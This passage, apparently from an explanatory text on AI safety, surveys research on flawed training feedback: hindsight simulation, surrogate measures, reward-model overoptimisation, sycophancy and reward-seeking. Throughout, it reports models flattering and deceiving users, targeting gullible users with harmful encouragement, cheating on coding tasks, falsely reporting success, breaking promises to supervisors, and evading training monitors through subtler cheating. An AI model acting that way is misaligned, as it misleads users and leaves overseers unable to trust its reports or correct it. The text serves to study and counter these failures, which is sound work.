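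That comparison treats the early error as fixed, but training can enlarge it. An immediate rating of advice is partly a forecast. A shopper who rates a chatbot before the new television arrives is predicting that it will suit, largely from what the chatbot said. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tested whether evaluators give better feedback once they have seen the likely consequences. The main experiment worked as follows:

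1. A chatbot saw a table of three products with their prices and eight features each. The shopper could not see the table and needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution.
2. A larger language model played the shopper, questioned the chatbot, and bought one of the products or nothing.
3. In the hindsight version, the larger model also simulated what happened next, such as whether the purchase had the required feature. The ordinary version left out this step.
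4. The simulated shopper compared two such interactions and chose the better one. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train the chatbot.

The shopper's true benefit was scored as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the true benefit below zero. In one example, where no television had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

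The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Buyers rated the service, learned whether the product met their needs, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
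| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the chatbots almost equally, although one served them far worse. An overseer who collected only immediate feedback would have had little reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an imperfect simulator, because the chatbot cannot influence the simulated result by what it tells the shopper. This removes the reward for raising false hopes, but the simulator can still make errors of its own. If it overrates extended warranties, training will still favour a chatbot that sells them. The experiment hardly tested this risk, since whether a television had 8K resolution could be looked up in a table. Simulating the effects of medical or business advice is much harder, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

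### Short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes

Another way to shorten the wait is to measure early signs that predict the late outcome, as cancer researchers do when they use tumour size as a stand-in for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out how to combine several such signs:

1. In older records that include both the early measures and the late outcome, fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures.
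2. Run the new experiment, for example with half the users on a new chatbot, and collect only the early measures.
3. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

In the simplest version, the estimate is the sum of the effects on the early measures, each multiplied by that measure's weight in the formula.

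Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, using nine years of records. Over those years, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The effect in the first 18 months was 11.7 points, so projecting it forward would have given nearly twice the true average. The index, using a formula fitted to data from three other places in California, gave an estimate of 6.1 points from the same 18 months, but only 1.1 points from the first three months.

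The method needs comparable groups, which random assignment provides, and a formula that still holds in the new setting. It also needs the surrogacy assumption, which is the most likely to fail, that the change affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Suppose a new tutoring chatbot raises homework marks by giving away the answers. Pupils then practise less and do worse in the exam, but a formula based on homework marks predicts that they will do better. The data used in the estimate cannot reveal the failure, because the older records do not cover the new chatbot and the experiment does not yet include exam results.

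The forecast can also mislead when something else drives both the early and the late measures. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can make short-term engagement rise while long-term retention falls. For instance, people with more free time may use a service more this week and stay with it longer. A change that gets busy people to click more this week would not give them more free time, so they might not stay longer.

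*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign over time, but they knew of real cases. In one, Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. The participants agreed that nobody can validate a stand-in without running at least some long experiments.

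*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from 14 days of Netflix data with effects measured at 63 days. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But of the changes that deserved a launch on the 63-day evidence, the forecasts identified only 79% by one measure and 65% by another. High overall agreement can hide weak performance on the cases that matter, and an evaluator's overall accuracy can hide the same problem.

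Most of this evidence is about using a stand-in to measure the effect of a change. Training on a stand-in is more dangerous. One workshop participant described how a team might notice that users who are active after 7 days are often still active after 60, and then send everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60. Reinforcement learning searches for such shortcuts automatically, so developers who train on a stand-in need to keep checking it against real long-term outcomes from the models trained on it.

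### Evaluators need feedback too

Delay also affects how well evaluators learn to judge. Kahneman, a psychologist known for exposing the errors of experts, and Klein, a psychologist known for studying their successes, examined when expert intuition deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that it requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

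Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet these conditions. Some could recognise dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. By contrast, experts who forecast political events years ahead do no better than untrained newspaper readers. Skill can also vary within one job. Financial professionals and psychotherapists often get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements but little on long-term ones, so success with short-term judgements can make them overconfident about long-term ones.

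Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he had picked out. Something similar can happen when people train a chatbot on their own ratings. If they prefer answers that match their opinions, the chatbot learns to agree with them, and its agreement then looks like evidence that they were right.

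A contractor who compares chatbot answers all day usually doesn't learn which answers were correct. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, such work is likely to make evaluators more confident but not more skilled, and confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Overseers can help by mixing gold-set items into the work and showing evaluators the gold judgement soon after each verdict, while keeping other items back to measure error rates. When outcomes take a long time to appear, overseers can record evaluators' verdicts and later show them how those verdicts turned out.

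Kahneman and Klein also recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member takes two minutes to write down why. People can think of more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain. Like the simulated results in RLHS, a premortem gives evaluators some benefit of hindsight without waiting for the real outcome, though only for failures that somebody can imagine.

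### When the decisive error may show only after release

In some cases, waiting for feedback is too risky. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about plans to have AI agents do safety research. Capabilities researchers train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Safety researchers cannot work this way with dangerous models. They have to estimate the risk from indirect tests, and they may not learn that an estimate was too optimistic until after the model's release.

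The plan also links the estimates, because each generation of agents helps to assess the next. A dangerous model that passes its assessment then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do such hard-to-supervise work reliably the first time, because trial and error cannot correct them safely.

One reply is that developers can learn gradually, by testing their safety methods on weaker models, whose mistakes do little harm, and releasing stronger ones in stages, at first to a few users and with limited permissions. Tests on existing models do reveal faults. Bowkis and colleagues themselves cite developers' findings from April 2026 that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They also accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the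 models' written reasoning often makes their intentions explicit.

Staged release works well against failures that are frequent and quick to appear, but it gives weaker assurance against rare ones. If 10,000 trial tasks produce no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day at a million daily tasks. Each stage also has to last longer than the harm takes to appear, so a two-week limited release would not reveal effects that take ten weeks. Restricting what a model can do makes a stage safer but also less informative. For example, testing a model without access to a payment system does not show how it would behave with access.

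Tests on weaker models are useful only if the link between test results and later behaviour is the same for the stronger model. The formula in a surrogate index depends on a similar assumption. Developers can partly check it by writing down before each release what they expect to go wrong and how often, then comparing that with what happens. A good record over several generations of models is evidence that their forecasts are sound, but it is weaker evidence for a model with a new ability that affects the tests themselves, such as recognising when it is being tested.

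Partial feedback therefore answers the argument when people can notice an error and survive it. In these cases, developers can wait for the results of each stage before widening access, and require approval before any irreversible action. The argument still holds when a model's first serious failure could be catastrophic. The developer then has to decide on indirect evidence, including many studies that may share the same flaw.

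## Training against a signal that can be gamed

Basing a decision on flawed evidence is risky, but training a model on flawed feedback is worse. Measuring a model with a poor evaluator produces a wrong score, while training on that evaluator's verdicts reinforces whatever scored well, including answers that scored well only because the evaluator misjudged them.

### How approval rises while answers stay the same

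Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. Evaluators accept 95% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so

approval = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82%

Suppose training then leaves correctness at 80% but makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators accept 60% of them:

approval = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 88%

The score has risen by six points, but users get as many wrong answers as before, and those answers are now harder to spot. The model could even get worse without anyone noticing, because at the new acceptance rate, correctness could fall to 63% before approval dropped below the original 82%.

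Correcting for the evaluators' known error rates does not help if those rates are out of date. An overseer who still assumes 30% false acceptances and 5% false rejections would calculate that 89% of the answers are now correct. Overseers therefore have to measure the error rates again on the trained model's outputs.

In this example, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of acceptance from 30% to 95%, while making it more convincing raises the chance only to 60%. When the model can find the right answer, even flawed verdicts mostly push it toward that answer. On questions beyond its ability, training can only improve the presentation. Gaming is therefore likely to be worst on hard tasks, where evaluators are also least reliable.

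Selection produces a milder version of the problem even when no output is trying to impress anyone. Treat a score as true quality plus an error. The outputs with the highest scores tend to be good, but they also tend to be the ones with lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and both follow a bell-shaped normal curve:

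expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error have equal variance, an output that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better in quality. In this simple case, harder selection never lowers quality, but it improves quality less than the score suggests. Quality falls when the relationship between score and quality no longer holds at the extremes. For example, longer answers may be better across the range of lengths that evaluators saw, but a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond that range.

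Random errors in the labels also do more harm in training than in measurement. A reward model that has learned from a limited number of noisy labels gives some outputs the same wrong score every time, and training against it can exploit those mistakes just as it exploits the evaluators' systematic errors.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure carefully how quality rises and then falls as developers optimise harder. This required a huge number of quality judgements, so they replaced people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold one.

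They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(probability under the optimised model / probability under the starting model)

The average is over the optimised model's outputs, and the logarithm is natural. KL is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the optimised model assigns more probability to outputs that the starting model rarely produced. The curves use the square root of KL, written d.

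The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model itself does not change. It writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, which gives KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes. The gold reward followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The gold reward is zero for the starting model, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The number a sets how steeply the gold reward rises with d, and b sets how quickly the gains wear off. The researchers fitted a and b to the data separately for each method. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

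| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 answers. Beyond about 150, the reward model increasingly picks answers that it mistakenly overrates, while the winning answer's score keeps rising.

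Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then used it to correctly predict results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so optimisation against them could go further. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. Larger language models did not overoptimise sooner, but the study tested only two sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, so a safe value of KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe value for another.

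Because a model supplied the gold scores, the curves measure the gap between a reward model and its evaluator, but not the gap between the evaluator and the truth, which caused the fake grasps. The models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

Overoptimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning fits these methods well too, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not cure the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

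How far to optimise also depends on how many labels the developer has. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes log M, further optimisation adds risk but no benefit. The logarithm makes labels a slow remedy. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments again used a large reward model as the gold standard, and the only label errors they included were random. More labels from people who share a blind spot would do even less.

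### Rare errors with very high scores

The formula for lucky errors assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. If large errors are more common than under a normal curve (heavy-tailed), optimisation can go wrong much faster.

Suppose the quality of a model's outputs has a standard deviation of one point, and an evaluator scores it perfectly except for a bug that gives one output in 10,000 a score of 100, whatever its quality. A test on 1,000 random outputs has a 90% chance of missing the bug. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 outputs is fairly safe, because the bug rarely affects any of them and the chosen output is usually about 2.5 points better than average. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100,000 almost always selects an output affected by the bug, which is on average no better than one picked at random.

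Limiting KL offers little protection here. A model that triggers the bug in 1% of its outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by one point at a KL of only 0.04. Raising true quality by one point takes a KL of at least 0.5, so training with a KL penalty would favour exploiting the bug. Automated tests are prone to such errors because a program that tricks the test into reporting success gets full marks however bad it is.

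### Evaluators who are short of time

The approval example depends on the assumption that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. The model answered questions about long stories and wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and did not know whether it came from the model before or after RLHF.

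| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests, so they were not getting lazy. The wrong answers had become harder for them to catch. On the stories, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests, which the programs often passed.

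These results need a large caveat. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The language model saw only a short opening, which in about 87% of cases did not contain the answer. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and its reward could not depend on whether its answers were correct. A rerun of the version with the general reward model used a newer language model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When the stories were cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the score did not rise at the expense of accuracy as it had in the original.

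The reviewers did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original figures are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. They are better evidence about tasks where neither the model nor the evaluator can tell what is right, which may include some hard-to-supervise tasks.

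### Ratings from users

User ratings are free and plentiful, but users often don't know whether an answer is correct and may simply enjoy hearing that they are right. A model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It started out with safety training and behaved well in almost all the test situations. Within a few rounds it learned to:

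- agree with users' political views, however extreme;
- tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, or talk them out of the trip;
- encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, if they would reward it for doing so.

The researchers then had most users give sensible ratings, while a small share rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful plans. Background notes hinted at which users were easily led. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged only their harmful plans. The sensible ratings did not prevent this, because the chatbot could earn good ratings from both groups by treating them differently.

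Such behaviour is easy to miss. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing none of the 2%, and scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not get worse. Language models gave the ratings, and the notes made gullible users easier to identify than they may be in real life, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is.

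A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. The trial relied on users' approval, as the added reward did, so it could not reveal the problem. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

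### Automated tests

A unit test measures only part of what its designers care about, so a model can game it even though flattery doesn't work on it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists ways current models raise their scores, such as writing the expected answers straight into a program, training on the test data, and playing down problems in their reports. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four kinds of environment with a built-in loophole, such as a score that the model could tamper with or an exam that it marked itself. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

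Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. The coding results in which Claude Opus 4.7 often tried to cheat and GPT-5.5 often falsely reported success show how models behave on tasks that are impossible to pass honestly. Bowkis and colleagues observe that these behaviours seem to get worse as tasks get harder, as one would expect if models turn to gaming when they cannot do the work.

### From single tricks to a general habit

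Developers can fix a local problem such as a model skipping a failing test. But a model might instead learn to work out what the evaluator rewards and do that on any task, which researchers call reward-seeking. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can skip tests out of habit without considering the evaluator. A reward-seeking model also behaves well whenever good behaviour earns the reward.

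That makes reward-seeking hard to detect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate the motives by changing what a model believes:

1. The researchers train one copy of a model on invented articles and reports. These state, for example, that the automated grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another.
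2. They train a second copy on documents in which the preferences are swapped.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, without any mention of the grader.
4. The researchers subtract the rate at which the second copy uses the first style from the rate at which the first copy does.

The difference is large and positive if the model follows the grader, and negative if it follows the users. Telling the model about the grader in the prompt would be simpler, but capable models often recognise that as a test.

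The researchers applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found it needed the tool to finish the task.

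| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The invented documents seem to have made both copies of the early model more honest than usual, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty, so the gap between the copies is more informative than either copy's honesty rate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, also describes a user asking a late version of the model for an odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

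Training a model to reward-hack can strengthen its preference for the grader's style. Højmark and colleagues measured this preference at 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. A second, weaker reward-hacking model changed much less.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. The models and their training differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the two results which difference matters.

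### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that nobody set out to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology to describe this:

change in a trait's average = covariance between the trait and reinforcement

The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait get more reinforcement than outputs without it, whatever the reason. Suppose 20% of a model's answers sound confident, and confident answers are more often right. If one round of training makes confident answers 20% more likely, their share rises to 24%, even though no evaluator rewarded confidence itself. The model may later sound confident when it is wrong.

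Reward-seeking could spread in the same way, and the range of training tasks may affect how fast. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One possible pressure is variety in training, which *Physics of RL* hypothesizes makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its supporting toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

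Training on many environments can favor reasoning about what the grader wants over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose each of 1,000 training steps raises the odds that a model uses a habit by 1% if the habit helped on that step's task. A trick that works in only one of 100 equally common environments helps about 10 times, which raises its odds by about 10%. Reasoning about what the grader wants helps all 1,000 times, which multiplies its odds by about 21,000. If those odds began at 1 to 10,000, the model would end up reasoning this way about two-thirds of the time. With a single environment, the trick's odds would have grown just as fast, so a trick that started out more common would have stayed more common.

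Honestly trying to do what the developer wants also works across environments, so variety does not by itself favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when evaluators make mistakes on some tasks, because a reward-seeking model scores higher on them, so adding tasks helps only if their scores are accurate.

Reward-seeking also makes oversight harder. A reward-seeking model may do well on honesty tests because it predicts that they reward honesty, and behave differently when it predicts that nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues point out that further training against bad behaviour may only teach such a model which behaviour its evaluators reward in that setting.

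### Stopping early and limiting drift

The simplest countermeasure is to stop training before quality falls. The reward model's score cannot show when quality starts to fall, so developers need gold judgements of outputs from successive versions of the model. They must hold these judgements out of training.

Detecting a fall in correctness from 80% to 75% takes about 560 gold judgements per version for a difference of two standard errors. A rise in the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept is easier to detect. In the approval example, 250 outputs would include about 50 wrong ones, and a rise in that share from 30% to 60% would exceed three standard errors. This check is worth running first because it needs fewer gold judgements and shows directly that the signal is becoming less reliable.

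A gold set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If developers compare 50 versions on the same 250 outputs and keep the best, they partly select for luck on that set, so they need a second set for the final check. On tasks without reliable gold judgements, developers cannot locate the peak.

Developers also commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

training target = score − c × KL

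A larger c keeps the model closer to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not give a better gold reward at any given KL, although they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. The penalty also applies to average behaviour, so a large change confined to a few conversations adds little to the penalty. If a chatbot changed drastically for 2% of users, with a KL of 5 in their conversations and none elsewhere, its average KL would be only 0.1.

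### Several reward models and fresh labels

Developers can train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, or use the average and reduce it when the scores differ. An output that exploits an accidental mistake in one reward model will usually score badly with another. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which these methods reduced overoptimisation. The methods cannot remove mistakes that all the reward models share. If every model is trained on judgments from people who watched the robot through the same camera, they will all give the fake grasp a high score.

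Collecting fresh labels during training deals with another cause of overoptimisation, because the model starts to produce outputs unlike any that the reward model has seen. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each stage, then

extra gold reward = b × d × log k

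With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 4, a single stage gives a gold reward of 2.6 and four stages give 4.0. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, and it must fail as the stages become very short. Developers also have to wait for labels at every stage.

Fresh labels correct the reward model's mistakes but not the evaluators'. Once evaluators accept 60% of wrong answers, a reward model trained on their latest verdicts will learn to score those answers highly too. Developers then have to improve the judgements, for example by giving evaluators more time, better tests, or a critic that points out flaws.

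### Penalising the cheating that gets caught

Many developers also run a monitor during training and lower the reward when it detects cheating. This discourages the cheating that the monitor detects, but may make undetected cheating relatively more rewarding. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of crude tricks and 10% of subtle ones. If 95% of the cheating is crude at first, the monitor catches 86% of all cheating. If the penalties then eliminate the crude tricks and leave the subtle ones, it catches only 10% of what remains. The number of alerts falls sharply, as it would if the model had stopped cheating altogether, so developers cannot tell from the alerts how much cheating remains.

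Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour somewhat, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation. Mixing in ordinary safety training was even less effective. It improved the chatbot's results on safety tests but did little to reduce the manipulation, which could give its developers false confidence.

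*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different use for the monitor. When the monitor detects a trick, the training procedure confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of adjustable numbers, which the developers delete after training. The model can still earn a reward by cheating openly, so it has less to gain from hiding. In the experiments, deleting the extra numbers also removed some tricks that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. So far, the researchers have tried this only with small models and simple monitors. Better methods are needed in practice, since the researchers also report that reward hacking by recent models has contributed to real incidents.

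### How far better graders will carry

All these countermeasures depend at some point on a judgement that the model has not learned to game. Developers can keep supplying such judgements as long as people, with whatever help they have, can recognise a bad result. How long that will last is a matter of opinion. Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, summarises the view of the guest, who was first author on the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke for himself, expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

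Christiano's view is an experienced researcher's forecast, not a measurement, but it fits the evidence on gaming. Better graders make the evaluator harder to fool, but more capable models are better at fooling it. He hopes that AI systems will find a lasting solution themselves during a period of very rapid progress. People would then have to judge whether that solution works or only looks convincing.

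## Choosing what to score: results, steps or tests

Developers can also improve a feedback signal by scoring something that is easier to judge. For example, the developers of an AI system that prepares tax returns could score the result by waiting for the tax office's decision on each return, which is definitive but may take months. They could score the steps by having an accountant approve each line as the system fills it in. This gives faster feedback, but the accountant charges for every line and makes mistakes. Or they could run a test, such as a program that checks whether the totals add up. The program costs almost nothing to run, but it would accept a return that leaves out half the income if the totals were consistent.

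### Results and lucky answers

Outcome supervision bases the reward only on the final result, usually giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When developers already know the answer, scoring an attempt takes a single comparison, so they can score millions.

The score carries little information on long tasks, because it does not show which action went wrong, and it may carry none on very hard tasks. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the developers sample 64 attempts, there is a 99.4% chance that all of them score 0, which leaves no success for training to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of MolReasoner, a chemistry system that received rewards too rarely to learn anything from them until its developers trained it on examples.

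A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. If a model knows the answers to half of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, it gets 75% right on average, and a third of its right answers are luck. With ten options per question, one right answer in 11 is luck. Training rewards the lucky answers as much as the others.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", and gave the correct answer, 12. This does little harm in a school exercise, but in medicine the same faulty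 reasoning may lead to the wrong treatment for the next patient.

### Scoring each step

Process supervision scores every step of the work. Human evaluators usually read a solution in order and mark the first mistake. Developers then use these marks to train a step-level reward model (often called a process reward model), which scores new solutions without a person.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of scoring results and scoring steps on language tasks, using grade-school math word problems. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model.

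| What the model learned from | How the researchers selected a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
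| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from final answers gave nearly as many right answers with far less labelling, since a final answer is a few tokens long and a worked solution is hundreds. But many more of those right answers had faulty reasoning. The gap between the last two rows is too small to mean much, because the 4.4% could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.3%, depending on whether one rater or both had to object to a step.

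Surprisingly, the reward model trained on final answers agreed more often with people's step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that it found sound steps easier to recognise than right answers, which it would have had to work out. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. In other settings a bad step can raise the score, as when a chatbot manipulates a user into giving it a good rating.

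Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and about 800,000 step labels. Their step-level reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the researchers multiplied these together:

score of a solution = P(step 1 is correct) × P(step 2 is correct) × … × P(last step is correct)

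Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions, because ten steps at 95% each give 60%, while 40 such steps give 13%. Taking the lowest step score instead would give 95% in both cases. The choice between the two methods hardly mattered in this experiment.

A version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each method picked one per problem. The step-level reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, the reward model trained on final answers for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%. The two reward models had learned from different data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds of model trained on the same solutions, labelled by the large step-level model instead of by people. Training on step labels again gave better results at every amount of data tested. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier study found similar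 final-answer accuracy for both methods because it had too few step labels to show the difference.

They also found that labelling mostly wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. The labellers saw the correct final answer to every problem, which evaluators don't have on hard-to-supervise tasks. And Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Choosing from 1,860 solutions is already a fair amount of optimisation, but training can apply much more. Even with selection alone, the reward model trained on final answers did slightly worse on the easiest problems as the number of candidates grew, while the step-level one did not.

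### Step scores outside mathematics

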